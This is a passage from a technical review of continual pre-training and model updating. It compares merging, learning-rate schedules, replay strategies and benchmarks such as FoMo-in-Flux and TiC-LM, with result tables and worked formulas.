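Merging thus keeps a tenth of each change. A lower learning rate would also make the changes smaller, but when Roth and colleagues tried this without merging, the model learned less and the overall balance was worse.

With merging, retention rose during the first few updates and ended slightly above its starting level. The model also gained a lot of new knowledge, though less than with full fine-tuning. Raising $w$ from 0.85 towards 0.95 preserved more of the old ability but slowed learning.

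Extra compute also helped more with merging. Roth and colleagues varied the budget from a quarter to six times the standard amount and combined the two scores as their geometric mean, the square root of their product. The combined score soon peaked with plain fine-tuning, because forgetting outweighed the extra learning, but with merging it kept rising by about the same amount each time the budget doubled.

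They tried two other merging rules. ZeroShot-merge, which brought similar benefits, fine-tunes the original model for every update and adds the result to the running average. Finetune-merge continues from the last merged model but averages the result with the original, $\theta_0$. With $w=0.9$, a tenth of an update's change remains after one merge and a hundredth after two, so earlier learning soon fades.

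The same group explored more combinations in *How to Merge Your Multimodal Models Over Time?*. One was offline merging, which fine-tunes a separate copy of the original model for each update and averages all the copies. These are the combined scores after 20 updates:

| Method | Combined score |
|---|---|
| Offline merging | 54.6 |
| Offline merging with replay | 58.2 |
| Offline merging with replay, favouring recent copies | 58.9 |
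| Sequential fine-tuning with replay | 59.1 |

Replay accounted for most of the improvement. The last two scores are effectively tied, since the standard deviation across three runs of moving-average merging was about 0.9.

Moving-average merging had the best balance over 20 updates. Replacing the simple average with more elaborate formulas, such as ones that discard small weight changes, made little difference.

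The results for 100 updates are less clear. The main text reports that moving-average merging remained best, but an appendix ranks ZeroShot-merge first on the combined score and moving-average merging third because of poor retention. Judging from the formulas, this may be because moving-average merging keeps adding changes to the original weights, so a long stream can carry the model far from them. ZeroShot-merge averages models that are each only one update away from the original. The experiment also reused the value of $w$ chosen for 20 updates, and giving the old model more weight might have improved retention.

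### Lowering the peak learning rate from round to round

Normally, each update raises the learning rate to the same peak and then lowers it. Roth and colleagues found that a peak of 0.00001 worked best. Higher peaks caused more forgetting early on, while lower ones limited learning.

Their autoregressive schedule instead lowers the peak from one update to the next. It draws one long curve over all the updates so far, including the current one, and reads off the curve's height where the current update begins. That height becomes the update's peak. For a cosine curve and updates of equal length, ignoring the warm-up, the peak for update $T$ is

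$$\eta_T=\frac{\eta_1}{2}\left[1+\cos\left(\pi\,\frac{T-1}{T}\right)\right].$$

The developer doesn't need to know how many updates will follow, because the schedule redraws the curve each time.

A reciprocal square-root curve falls more slowly in the long run. With $N$ steps per update and a warm-up of $W$ steps, its peaks are approximately

$$\eta_T=\eta_1\sqrt{\frac{W}{W+(T-1)N}}.$$

This table gives the peaks as a percentage of the first one, with a warm-up that takes a tenth of each update:

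| Curve | Update 1 | Update 2 | Update 4 | Update 10 | Update 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine | 100 | 50 | 15 | 2.4 | 0.6 |
| Reciprocal square root | 100 | 30 | 18 | 10 | 7 |

The cosine version improved retention but severely limited new learning, as its tiny later peaks would suggest. The square-root version retained much more than the ordinary schedule and learned nearly as much. When every update used the same peak, the two curves gave almost identical results, so lowering the peaks seems to have made the difference. Li and colleagues later tried autoregressive schedules on language models.

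The temperature in CLIP's loss also needs to carry over between rounds. The pre-trained models had all learned a value of 0.01. Resetting it to 0.1 at the start of the updates lowered retention by about 20%.

### The order of updates

Roth and colleagues arranged the same concepts in several orders to imitate different patterns of user requests. The final scores were surprisingly close. Starting with rare concepts gave 55.2% for knowledge accumulation and 65.6% for retention, while going from easy to hard concepts gave 53.8% and 64.3%.

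The order of concepts affected intermediate versions of the model more than the final one, which matters because users work with every version. Random order gave the steadiest progress. The model learned least efficiently when similar concepts were placed next to each other, although this might be expected to reduce forgetting.

Two data orders gave worse final results. Adding datasets one after another lowered retention to as low as 62.8%, compared with 64.4% for random order, probably because each dataset has its own visual style. Starting with common concepts and ending with rare ones made the model forget many of the common ones.

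When Roth and colleagues split the same data and total compute into 50 or 200 updates instead of 20, plain fine-tuning learned less and forgot more. Merging was much less sensitive to the number of updates. A developer who doesn't need each fix immediately would therefore do better to collect requests into fewer, more varied updates.

### Which old data to replay

Replaying earlier updates mattered more than replaying web data from pre-training. The table compares different mixtures with the default one.

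| Web data (%) | New concepts (%) | Earlier updates (%) | Result compared with the default |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33 | 34 | 33 | Default |
| 50 | 50 | 0 | Knowledge −14, retention −2.5 |
| 80 | 10 | 10 | No improvement |
| 5 | 48 | 47 | Knowledge +2.2, retention −0.3 |
| 0 | 10 | 90 | Best balance of the five |

When training left out data from earlier updates, knowledge accumulation fell by more than the 9 points that fine-tuning normally gained. The model apparently ended up worse on the 41 training datasets than it was before the first update, even though half its training data came from the web.

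The best mixture used no web data and drew only a tenth of its examples from the new concepts. With this mixture, each round resembles training on all the updates so far, mixed together.

The choice of web data still affected retention. Replacing the default sample with an equally large one from DataComp-Small, an unfiltered web collection, raised retention by up to 2.4 points and barely changed new learning. Roth and colleagues suspect that DataComp-Small's greater range of languages and cultures helped.

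Replay isn't always associated with better general ability. *Mind the Gap* (2025) trained CLIP on CIFAR-100 in stages and then tested it on other datasets. The replay methods lost more zero-shot accuracy than the methods without replay, although the two groups also differed in other ways.

### From curated concepts to web data

FoMo-in-Flux represents planned updates well, where a developer knows which concepts a model is missing and can collect clean examples of them. A web crawl mixes new and familiar material, and many of its captions are poor. In FoMo-in-Flux, familiar concepts return only if the developer replays them, so the benchmark may overstate how much deliberate replay a web stream needs.

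The gains in new knowledge may also be larger than web data would produce, because the training captions contain the class names used in the tests and some datasets are very unlike ordinary photographs. When Roth and colleagues fine-tuned the model on one dataset at a time, accuracy rose from about 12% to 100% on a set of simple synthetic shapes but didn't change on the everyday photographs of Open Images.

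The benchmark also doesn't measure how well a model adapts to changes in the world, because its chronological stream orders datasets by release date rather than by when the pictures were taken.

The merging results depend on a strong starting model. Keeping 90% of the old weights makes sense when those weights were trained on two billion image-text pairs and all the updates together use only about 14.5 million examples. In TiC-CLIP, the model started from random weights and each yearly chunk supplied a large part of its training, so holding it close to an early checkpoint would have preserved less knowledge and slowed learning more. This may be one reason patching helped much less than replay in that study.

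## Learning-rate schedules and replay for language models

The learning rate sets how far each update moves a model's weights. Developers usually lower it towards the end of pre-training so that the weights settle where the loss is low. If training continues from the final checkpoint at that low rate, the model will learn little from the new data. Raising the rate again, called re-warming, restores learning but can make the model forget some of what it learned before.

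Most language models follow a cosine schedule, as CLIP does. After the warm-up, the learning rate falls over $T$ steps according to

$$\eta_t=\eta_{\min}+\frac{\eta_{\max}-\eta_{\min}}{2}\left[1+\cos\left(\pi\,\frac{t}{T}\right)\right].$$

With a maximum of 0.0003 and a minimum of 0.00003, the learning rate is 0.000165 halfway through and a tenth of its peak at the end.

Gupta, Thérien and colleagues (2023), in *Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models*, tested re-warming the learning rate on a Pythia model with 410 million parameters. The model had already been trained on 300 billion tokens of the Pile, an English collection that includes web pages, code and scientific papers. The researchers continued training it, without replay, on up to 297 billion tokens of SlimPajama, a newer collection from similar sources.

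The re-warmed models used peak learning rates of 0.5, 1 and 2 times the original 0.0003. Higher peaks gave a lower final loss on SlimPajama but a higher one on the Pile. A model kept at a constant rate did best on SlimPajama for the first 100 billion tokens, but the re-warmed models then overtook it. After 200 billion tokens, even a model trained from scratch on SlimPajama was ahead of the constant-rate model. The re-warmed models also finished ahead of the model trained from scratch, so their earlier training on the Pile was still useful.

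The length of the warm-up hardly mattered. Skipping the warm-up caused a brief spike in the loss, but after 50 billion tokens the results were much the same with or without it. Starting from an earlier Pile checkpoint didn't help either, which suggests that the final checkpoint had not lost plasticity.

Re-warming raised the loss even when Gupta and colleagues continued training on the Pile itself. The same group measured this effect in *Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models* (Ibrahim, Thérien and colleagues, 2024). With a peak learning rate of 0.0003, the Pile loss rose by up to 0.10 when training continued on the Pile and 0.35 when it switched to SlimPajama. With a peak of 0.0006, the increases were 0.20 and 0.45. About 30% to 45% of the initial increase seen with SlimPajama therefore occurred without any change in the data. Gupta and colleagues suggest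 that re-warming pushes the model out of a minimum and that the model returns to it as the learning rate falls.

### Re-warming with replay, compared with joint training

Ibrahim and colleagues combined re-warming with replay and compared the results with joint training. They used models with 405 million and about 10 billion parameters, both pre-trained on 300 billion tokens of the Pile. They continued training both models on 300 billion tokens of SlimPajama and, in a separate test, trained only the smaller model on 200 billion tokens of German web text.

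They first checked that the learning rate has to fall again after re-warming. Models trained at a constant rate of either 0.00003 or 0.0003 learned less from the new data than models whose rate rose to a peak and then decayed.

In these experiments, replayed tokens replace new ones, so replay adds no compute. With 5% replay, the English update uses 285 billion tokens from SlimPajama and 15 billion from the Pile. The table gives final losses for the smaller model, whose Pile loss was 2.17 before either update.

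| Replay | Pile, after SlimPajama | SlimPajama | Pile, after German | German |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.44 | 2.50 | 3.56 | 1.11 |
| 1% | 2.26 | 2.50 | 2.83 | 1.12 |
| 5% | 2.23 | 2.51 | 2.57 | 1.12 |
| 10% | 2.21 | 2.51 | 2.46 | 1.13 |
| 25% | – | – | 2.33 | 1.16 |
| 50% | 2.16 | 2.54 | 2.24 | 1.22 |
| Joint training | 2.17 | 2.53 | 2.26 | 1.25 |

Using 1% replay of old text prevented two thirds of the forgetting in the English update and about half in the German one, with almost no effect on learning. Ibrahim and colleagues chose 5% replay for the English update and 25% for the German one, where the data changed more.

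They report that the German update with 25% replay matched joint training because the average of the two losses was 1.75 in both cases. However, the updated model was better on German and worse on the Pile, where its loss was 0.07 higher, or about 7% higher perplexity. The gain in German offsets this in the average, but a developer who cares mainly about English might not consider the two models equal.

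Benchmark scores were also close. After the German update with replay, the average score on English tasks was 32.5%, compared with 32.4% for joint training and 29.2% for the update without replay. The original model had scored 34.0%, so some English ability was lost even with replay. Most of the German tests were too hard for a model of this size. On the one informative test, HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a passage, the updated model scored 31.0% and the jointly trained one 30.5%.

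These are the results for the 10-billion-parameter model:

| Training | Pile loss | SlimPajama loss | Average of 13 benchmark scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pile only | 1.75 | 2.24 | 43.5 |
| SlimPajama only | 2.08 | 2.05 | 45.4 |
| Update without replay | 1.98 | 2.00 | 47.5 |
| Update with 5% replay | 1.79 | 2.00 | 47.7 |
| Joint training | 1.72 | 2.02 | 48.0 |

The benchmark average doesn't show how much the models differed on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge. The jointly trained model scored 37.8% and the updated model 28.8%, where guessing would give 25%. Without MMLU, the updated model would have the higher average, 49.3 against 48.9. Ibrahim and colleagues trained each model only once, so we can't tell whether joint training reliably gives this advantage on MMLU.

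### How much compute the update saved

A common estimate is that training takes six operations per parameter per token. For the 10-billion-parameter model, which has 9.6 billion parameters to be precise, the update on 300 billion tokens took about

$$6\times(9.6\times10^9)\times(3\times10^{11})\approx1.7\times10^{22}$$

operations. Joint training on 600 billion tokens took twice as many, so updating saved half the compute. The German update saved 60%, because it used 200 billion tokens where joint training used 500 billion.

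These figures exclude the tokens used to train the original checkpoint, which makes sense for a developer who starts from a published model. A developer who also trained that checkpoint would process 600 billion tokens in total with the English update, a third fewer than the 900 billion needed with retraining.

The experiments cover only one update after the initial pre-training. Ibrahim and colleagues also tried training on SlimPajama one domain at a time, such as Wikipedia and then code. This worked poorly, and they advise developers to mix the domains in each update if they can.

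### Schedules with no fixed end

A cosine schedule requires the developer to decide the length of training in advance, and every new round means re-warming. Ibrahim and colleagues proposed "infinite" schedules to avoid both problems. After the first warm-up, the learning rate falls to a moderate constant value and stays there for as long as new data arrives. When the developer needs a finished model, a short annealing phase lowers the rate to its minimum:

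$$\eta(s)=\eta_{\text{const}}\left(\frac{\eta_{\min}}{\eta_{\text{const}}}\right)^s,$$

where $s$ goes from 0 to 1 during annealing. If the constant rate is 0.0001 and the minimum is 0.00003, the rate halfway through annealing is about 0.000055. As in Garg and colleagues' test of a constant rate, the next round continues from the checkpoint saved before annealing, so the rate never has to rise again. Roth and colleagues' autoregressive schedule for CLIP also works without a fixed end, but it re-warms to a lower peak in each round.

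Ibrahim and colleagues tested infinite schedules on three random chunks of SlimPajama of 100 billion tokens each. Final losses were similar to those with repeated cosine schedules. But the chunks had the same distribution, so this was an easy test of forgetting.

Singh, Janson and colleagues (2025) used streams whose data changed much more in *Beyond Cosine Decay*. They trained a masked autoencoder on ImageNet, then on photographs of places, then on satellite images used to assess fire risk. They also trained a language model with 570 million parameters on 100 billion tokens each of English text, code and German text.

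The table shows linear-probe accuracy on images after the whole stream and, for the language model, average accuracy on seven English benchmarks after training on code. With replay, the image model drew on a buffer of 5% of each dataset, and half of the language model's training data was old text. For language, the infinite schedule's scores are the better of those from two constant learning rates.

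| Test | Cosine | Infinite | Cosine with replay | Infinite with replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 33.39 | 36.38 | 54.35 | 57.50 |
| All three image datasets | 39.69 | 41.22 | 48.87 | 50.18 |
| English benchmarks | 38.58 | 40.09 | 46.37 | 46.81 |

The infinite schedule consistently reduced forgetting, but replay helped far more. On ImageNet, replay added about 21 points and the schedule about 3. In the language experiment, the schedule's advantage shrank from 1.5 points to 0.4 once the model also used replay.

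Replay didn't always help with the cosine schedule. In a smaller experiment on CIFAR-10 with two new classes per chunk, storing 40% of the old images lowered average accuracy from 58.2% to 54.0% with the cosine schedule, but raised it from 60.0% to 61.5% with the infinite schedule. Singh and colleagues think repeated re-warming made the model overfit the small buffer.

Models trained with the infinite schedule learned slightly less from code than those trained with the cosine schedule when the constant learning rate was 0.0001, and about as much when it was 0.0002. Singh and colleagues also conclude that models adapt better to German with the infinite schedule, but the German scores were 28.10 and 28.06 at the two constant rates and 28.09 with cosine.

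In the language experiment, the cosine schedule always returned to a peak of 0.0003, while the infinite schedules stayed at 0.0001 or 0.0002. Gupta and colleagues had already found that lower peaks cause less forgetting, so some of the infinite schedules' advantage may come from their lower rates rather than from avoiding re-warming. Testing the cosine schedule with lower peaks would help separate the two effects.

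### Replay, gradient alignment or a larger model

Replay can also be added to the new data instead of replacing some of it, but this takes extra compute that could be used to train a larger model. In *Revisiting Replay and Gradient Alignment for Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models*, Abbes, Subbaraj and colleagues (2025) compared these two uses of compute. They trained Llama-type models with 99 million to 6 billion parameters on English, French and German in turn, with 100 billion tokens of each. They also trained the one-billion-parameter model on a longer stream that added Arabic and Japanese.

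They combined replay with gradient alignment, which tries to find weights where learning from one example also helps with others. A gradient gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest. If $g_{\text{new}}$ and $g_{\text{old}}$ are the gradients for new and old text, a small step on the new text changes the old loss by about

$$-\beta\,g_{\text{new}}\cdot g_{\text{old}},$$

where $\beta$ is the learning rate. Suppose the old gradient is $(2,1)$ and $\beta$ is 0.01. A new gradient of $(1,1)$ gives a dot product of 3, so the step lowers the old loss by 0.03. A new gradient of $(1,-3)$ gives $-1$, and the step raises the old loss by 0.01.

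Calculating these products for every pair of examples would take a lot of computation, so Abbes and colleagues used an approximate method called Reptile. Put simply, after every 500 batches it keeps only a tenth of the change those batches made to the weights. Roth and colleagues merged CLIP models in the same way, but only once per update. Earlier theoretical work showed that, with a small learning rate, repeating the Reptile step favours weights where the gradients of different batches point in similar directions. When the batches contain both old and new text, it should therefore favour changes that help with both. The step adds negligible overhead. Some of Reptile's benefit may also come from averaging weights, whether or not the gradients become better aligned.

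Replay and Reptile worked best together. The combination of 50% replay and Reptile produced the least forgetting at every model size, and it also worked on the five-language stream. The table shows average accuracy on three benchmarks of common sense and biomedical knowledge for the model with 560 million parameters:

| Training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Reptile only | 65.4 |
| 25% replay | 66.4 |
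| 25% replay with Reptile | 67.5 |
| Joint training | 67.3 |

The one-billion-parameter model gained little on these benchmarks from combining replay with Reptile. With Reptile, the six-billion-parameter model scored 76.8 at 25% replay and 77.1 at 50%, well above the 72.6 for joint training. Abbes and colleagues suggest that learning the languages in sequence may have acted as a useful curriculum.

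Extra English training is another possible explanation, because the benchmarks are in English. With 50% replay, each later language adds 100 billion tokens of text from earlier languages. If replay samples those languages equally, the model trains on about 250 billion tokens of English by the end, compared with 100 billion in one pass over the joint data.

If a share $\alpha$ of each batch is old text, the compute per new token rises by a factor of $1/(1-\alpha)$, which is 1.33 for 25% replay and 2 for 50%. Abbes and colleagues fitted curves to the results from their four model sizes and found that 25% replay was a better use of compute than a larger model without replay. Raising replay from 25% to 50% helped less than spending the same compute on a larger model with 25% replay.

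Even 50% replay can be a good choice when the compute needed to run the model matters. With 50% replay, the 560-million-parameter model ended with about the same loss across the three languages as a model nearly twice its size without replay. The two took about the same compute to train, but the smaller one takes less to run.

### Why replay changes the end point of training

In *Towards Understanding Continual Factual Knowledge Acquisition of Language Models*, Wang, Shang and colleagues (2026) offer a theory of why replay preserves facts better than penalties on weight change do. They analysed a one-layer transformer that learns facts such as a person's employer. Each token in the person's name adds to the scores of the possible answers, and training moves these scores towards values that reflect how often each answer appears with that token in the data.

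If the data contains only new facts, the scores end up reflecting only those facts, however well the model knew the old ones. With replay, they reflect a mixture. If $\alpha$ is now the share of new data, the answer frequencies for a token become

$$p=(1-\alpha)\,p_{\text{old}}+\alpha\,p_{\text{new}}.$$

Suppose people called Ada all come from Leeds in the old data and from Porto in the new data. Training on the new data alone would teach the model that every Ada comes from Porto. With 20% replay, 20% of the Adas it sees still come from Leeds, and the model can use the rest of the name to help choose between the two cities.

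Wang and colleagues conclude that penalties such as EWC slow forgetting but don't change where training ends up. As a general claim, this is too strong. Consider one weight whose old value is 0 and whose best value for the new data is 1. If the new loss is $\tfrac12(w-1)^2$ and the penalty is $\tfrac12cw^2$, training settles at

$$w=\frac{1}{1+c}.$$

With $c=1$, the weight stops halfway, at 0.5. With $c=0.01$, it reaches 0.99, almost as if there were no penalty.

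Their own equations include a term for this effect. The conclusion depends on a further argument that an old fact survives only if every score connected to a token is important enough for the penalty to protect it. They consider this unrealistic for a model that stores many facts. EWC could therefore still work when the old knowledge depends on a few clearly important weights.

They tested the theory on real multi-layer models using invented biographies. The models first learned the biographies of 100,000 people, then those of 20,000 new people. The table shows how often Qwen2.5-0.5B gave the correct first token of a detail such as a birthplace. In the replay runs, old biographies made up 10% of the training data.

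| Method | Old people (%) | New people (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 25.2 | 95.4 |
| EWC, three strengths | 12.6–23.2 | 93.4–95.2 |
| Replay of generated text | 64.7 | 95.5 |
| Replay of two biographies each for half the old people | 82.8 | 95.6 |
| Replay of one biography for every old person | 94.2 | 95.5 |

EWC didn't help at any of the three strengths, whereas replay helped a lot. This agrees with the theory's practical prediction, but Wang and colleagues stopped training once the models did well on the new people, so the table doesn't directly show where training would have converged.

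The simple theory does not fully explain the result of replaying only half of the people in the old data. The model scored 82.8% overall, so even if it answered every question about the replayed people correctly, it must have scored about 66% on the others. Without replay, it scored only 25.2%. Training on some of these people must have helped the model use facts about the others, as in Zheng and colleagues' experiments on spurious forgetting.

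The generated text came from STOC, a method that Wang and colleagues designed for developers who don't have the original data. It selects the passages of new text that receive the most attention inside the model and has the old model continue them. STOC slightly outperformed an earlier method, which scored 62.6% on the people in the original data, but real biographies worked much better than either.

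### Scheduling replay by how quickly examples fade

Most replay methods pick old examples at random, although a model may forget some much faster than others. *When to Review* (Atreya, Batra and colleagues, 2026) instead adapts SuperMemo-2, an algorithm that schedules flashcards for human learners.

Whenever an example appears in training, its perplexity determines a recall score from 0 to 5. If the score is below 3, the example becomes due again at the next step. Otherwise, the gap before the next review is 1 step the first time, 6 the second, and then the previous gap multiplied by an "ease factor". This factor starts at 2.5 and changes after each review by

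$$0.1-(5-q)\,[0.08+0.02(5-q)],$$

where $q$ is the recall score. An example that always scores 5 returns after 1, 6, 17 and then 50 steps. One that always scores 3 has a shorter third gap, of 13 steps. The method schedules new examples in the same way and reserves up to 20% of each batch for old ones.

Atreya and colleagues updated TinyLlama (1.1 billion parameters) and an instruction-tuned Llama model (3 billion). The table shows accuracy in percent on questions about old and new Wikipedia text, and on GSM8K, a set of school math problems.

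| Method | TinyLlama, old text | TinyLlama, new text | Llama, old text | Llama, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 54.3 | 13.1 | 50.2 | 77.6 |
| No replay | 11.7 | 17.0 | 43.0 | 38.8 |
| Random replay | 25.2 | 13.6 | 46.2 | 6.8 |
| Hardest examples first | 27.4 | 38.8 | – | – |
| Spaced repetition | 49.0 | about 20 | 51.6 | 76.7 |

Spaced repetition preserved old knowledge best in both models and took only 3.5% longer than random replay. Choosing the hardest examples taught TinyLlama more about the new text but preserved much less of its old knowledge, so the timing of reviews seems to matter as well as the difficulty of the examples.

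The size of these effects is less certain. The questions follow MMLU's multiple-choice format, so guessing among four options would score about 25%, but several TinyLlama scores are far lower. The model may often have failed to give a valid answer, which would make the loss of knowledge look larger than it was.

The collapse on GSM8K with random replay is also surprising because Ibrahim and colleagues found that random replay preserved or improved benchmark scores. Atreya and colleagues trained only one model per method for the GSM8K comparison and don't know what caused the drop. One possible cause is damage to instruction-following, since they updated a model that had already learned to follow instructions, while Ibrahim and colleagues used models that had only been pre-trained.

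The method was also very sensitive to the proportion of old text in the training mixture. TinyLlama scored 49.6% on the old questions with 20% old text, but 23.4% with 35% and only 27.4% even with 95%. Atreya and colleagues attribute the drop to having less room for new data, but this doesn't easily explain why training on more old text would halve accuracy on the old questions. Repeating the runs with different random seeds would show whether 20% is reliably better.

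## 114 monthly web crawls: TiC-LM

The language models in the previous section received only a few large updates. Keeping a model current for a decade could take a hundred or more, and small losses from each update might add up. TiC-LM (Li et al.) tested this by training models on 114 Common Crawl snapshots in order, from May 2013 to July 2024.

In a 2024 workshop version of their work, Li and colleagues found that released models trained on data from before 2023 had up to 45% higher perplexity on nouns in Wikipedia articles from 2024 than on nouns in older articles.

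The TiC-LM models have one billion or three billion parameters. Each was trained on 110 billion tokens from the first crawl, and the rest of its training tokens were split equally among the other 113 months. The shorter runs used 220 billion tokens in total, which left about 1 billion for each monthly update. The longer runs, for the larger model only, used 440 billion, which left about 2.9 billion per update. The 113 updates took a total of about 1,500 GPU-hours in a shorter run and 4,500 in a longer one.

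For comparison, Li and colleagues trained a series of models from scratch, with data cutoffs about two years apart. Each was trained on as many tokens as the shorter continual run had used by that cutoff, reaching 220 billion for the last model, in July 2024. The whole series took 1.16 trillion tokens, 2.6 times as many as a longer continual run.

Li and colleagues tested the models on unseen pages from every crawl and on dated text from Wikipedia, Stack Exchange's question-and-answer sites, and the documentation of two Python libraries, covering 16 releases of NumPy (2017–2024) and 11 of PyTorch (2021–2024). All of these tests measure how well a model predicts the text. They had trouble finding accuracy-based versions that gave a clear signal at this scale.

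Each score on the dated tests is a model's loss minus the loss of the July 2024 retrained model on the same test period. A score of 0.05 means about 5% higher perplexity than that retrained model, and a negative score means lower perplexity.

### How the replay rules divide the training

Li and colleagues compared two replay rules. In month $t$, the 1/t rule takes $1/t$ of the tokens from the new crawl and the rest from earlier ones. The one-half rule always takes half the tokens from the new crawl. TiC-CLIP's full replay used the same proportions as the 1/t rule, but with only seven chunks.

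In month 100 of a 440-billion-token run, the 1/t rule allocates only about 29 million of the month's 2.9 billion tokens to new text, while the one-half rule allocates about 1.5 billion. If the one-half rule divides the other half equally among the earlier crawls, each gets about 15 million.

These differences accumulate. With $B$ the monthly budget, a crawl that arrives in month $m$ receives the following totals by the end of the stream:

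$$\text{1/t rule: } B\sum_{t=m}^{114}\frac1t,\qquad \text{one-half rule: } \frac B2\left(1+\sum_{t=m+1}^{114}\frac{1}{t-1}\right).$$

The table gives the totals in billions of tokens.

| Crawl | No replay | 1/t rule | One-half rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2nd | 2.9 | 12.6 | 7.8 |
| 50th | 2.9 | 2.4 | 2.7 |
| 100th | 2.9 | 0.41 | 1.7 |
| 114th | 2.9 | 0.03 | 1.5 |

Under the 1/t rule, the model ends up training nearly 500 times as much on the second crawl as on the last one, compared with about five times as much under the one-half rule.

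### Results on old, current and future crawls

The table shows results for the three-billion-parameter model after 440 billion tokens. The autoregressive schedule lowers the peak learning rate with each update, as in Roth and colleagues' work on CLIP.

| Method | Earlier months | Current month | Later months |
|---|---|---|---|
| No replay | 0.082 | −0.011 | 0.145 |
| No replay, autoregressive schedule | 0.058 | −0.002 | 0.148 |
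| Distillation (LwF) | 0.082 | −0.011 | 0.145 |
| EWC | 0.055 | 0.011 | 0.152 |
| 1/t replay | 0.001 | 0.044 | 0.164 |
| One-half replay | 0.007 | 0.007 | 0.151 |
| One-half replay, autoregressive schedule | −0.002 | 0.016 | 0.154 |
| Retrained series | −0.003 | 0.037 | 0.163 |

One-half replay with the autoregressive schedule came within 0.0001 (before rounding) of the retrained series on earlier months and did better on current and later months. Li and colleagues point out that continual training also produces more frequent checkpoints, each trained on more tokens, with less total compute.

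The extra tokens were important. In the 220-billion-token runs, where both approaches had the same number of tokens by each date, the same combination scored worse than the retrained series on both earlier months (0.025) and current ones (0.055).

As with TiC-CLIP, a developer who needs only the final model doesn't get the 2.6-fold saving, because training the July 2024 model alone took half as many tokens as the longer continual run. But retraining every month under the same token rule would have taken about 19 trillion tokens, over 40 times as many as the longer continual run.

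Without replay, the model did best on the current month but forgot much more. Longer training made the forgetting worse, raising the score on earlier months (lower is better) from 0.072 to 0.082, whereas with one-half replay the score fell from 0.024 to 0.007. The smaller model forgot slightly more without replay, but the methods ranked similarly at both sizes.

Distillation gave the same scores as plain sequential training to three decimal places and used about 30% more compute. Raising the weight of the distillation term in the loss made every score worse. Distillation may not have helped because the old model was only from the previous month, so late in the stream it had already forgotten much of the early material.

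EWC also used about 30% more compute. It reduced forgetting, but the autoregressive schedule had almost the same effect on earlier months, did better on the current month and needed no extra compute. One-half replay was better than EWC on all three measures.

### Why the best learning rate was so low

The initial training on the first crawl used a peak learning rate of 0.003. For the monthly updates, Li and colleagues got the best results on current months with a peak of 0.0001, 30 times lower. These are the scores for the larger model without replay in the 220-billion-token runs:

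| Peak learning rate | Earlier months | Current month | Later months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.197 | 0.083 | 0.209 |
| 0.0003 | 0.125 | 0.041 | 0.178 |
| 0.0001 | 0.072 | 0.027 | 0.161 |
| 0.00005 | 0.062 | 0.034 | 0.163 |
| 0.00003 | 0.060 | 0.042 | 0.165 |
| Autoregressive schedule | 0.058 | 0.040 | 0.166 |

Gupta et al. and Ibrahim et al. had recommended re-warming the learning rate to about its original peak. Li et al. suspect that the difference comes from the size and number of rounds. The earlier experiments had a few rounds of similar size, and their data changed in quality or language. TiC-LM's shorter runs have 113 updates, each with less than 1% as many tokens as the initial round.

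A high learning rate moves the weights far from values that suited the older crawls. A long round lets the model learn enough to make up for this, but a short round ends too soon, and the next one raises the rate again. Consecutive crawls are also similar, so the model rarely needs large changes.

The autoregressive schedule works much like a fixed low learning rate on a stream this long. Its peak falls roughly as $1/t$, so most rounds run close to the minimum of 0.00003. A fixed peak of 0.00003 gave nearly the same results.

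Li and colleagues chose their settings using only the first ten monthly updates, because a real developer can't tune on future data. Those months didn't reveal the long-term disadvantage of the higher rate. A peak of 0.0001 and the autoregressive schedule both scored 0.002 on earlier data over those months, but over the full stream they scored 0.072 and 0.058 respectively.

### Replay helps with some subjects and hurts with others

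The next table compares the replay rules by subject, using the 440-billion-token runs without the autoregressive schedule. Each cell gives the score on earlier periods, then on the current one. The mathematics questions come from a Stack Exchange site, and Stack Overflow is the Stack Exchange network's programming site.

| Test | No replay | One-half replay | 1/t replay | Retrained series |
|---|---|---|---|---|
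| Mathematics | 0.048 / 0.030 | 0.000 / −0.008 | −0.025 / −0.025 | −0.025 / −0.028 |
| NumPy | 0.054 / 0.070 | 0.029 / 0.038 | 0.035 / 0.038 | 0.008 / 0.008 |
| Stack Overflow | 0.017 / 0.045 | 0.027 / 0.065 | 0.039 / 0.087 | 0.012 / 0.056 |
| PyTorch | −0.020 / −0.002 | 0.020 / 0.032 | 0.106 / 0.119 | 0.035 / 0.057 |
| Wikipedia, changed text | 0.018 / 0.026 | 0.015 / 0.029 | 0.019 / 0.038 | 0.014 / 0.035 |
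| Wikipedia, unchanged text | 0.026 / 0.031 | 0.017 / 0.027 | 0.014 / 0.028 | 0.013 / 0.030 |

Replay helped with mathematics and NumPy because the older crawls were more useful for both. Crawls from before February 2016 were the most useful for mathematics. NumPy's origins go back to 1995, and material about it was most prominent in the early crawls. Without replay, models improved on NumPy until 2016 and then gradually forgot it.

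PyTorch appeared in 2016, so replaying older crawls means training on text that predates it. With the 1/t rule, perplexity on current PyTorch documentation was about 13% higher than without replay. Replay also hurt performance on Stack Overflow, where recent text was much more useful than old text.

The scores on later periods show which subjects benefited from the monthly updates. Without replay, models scored 0.175 on PyTorch documentation from after their latest crawl and −0.002 on current documentation, so new data helped a lot. On mathematics, they scored 0.013 on later questions, 0.030 on current ones and 0.048 on earlier ones. Earlier checkpoints count more in the average for later questions, and later checkpoints count more in the average for earlier questions, which suggests that updating without replay made the models worse at mathematics.

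The models' training data had become less useful for mathematics. The subject itself hardly changed over this period, so the models weren't replacing outdated answers with new ones. A developer could perhaps fix this by adding mathematics text to every update instead of replaying whole crawls. TiC-LM can't test that option because it uses only general web pages. Li and colleagues note that developers usually add separate collections such as Wikipedia and scientific papers.

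### Old facts on Wikipedia

The Wikipedia test focuses on proper nouns and particular passages, some changed between versions of an article and some unchanged. Performance on a given period often peaked years after the model had trained on that period's crawl, even without replay.

Models can apparently learn many of the same facts from later crawls. This is plausible because Öncel and colleagues found that most web addresses in the crawls they used had appeared in earlier ones. Another possible explanation, from Li and colleagues, is that Common Crawl reaches some Wikipedia articles long after they appear.

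Replay was less important here than on the crawls. On unchanged passages from earlier periods, the autoregressive schedule alone lowered the score from 0.026 to 0.010, and adding one-half replay lowered it only to 0.007. On changed passages, the score was 0.010 with or without replay.

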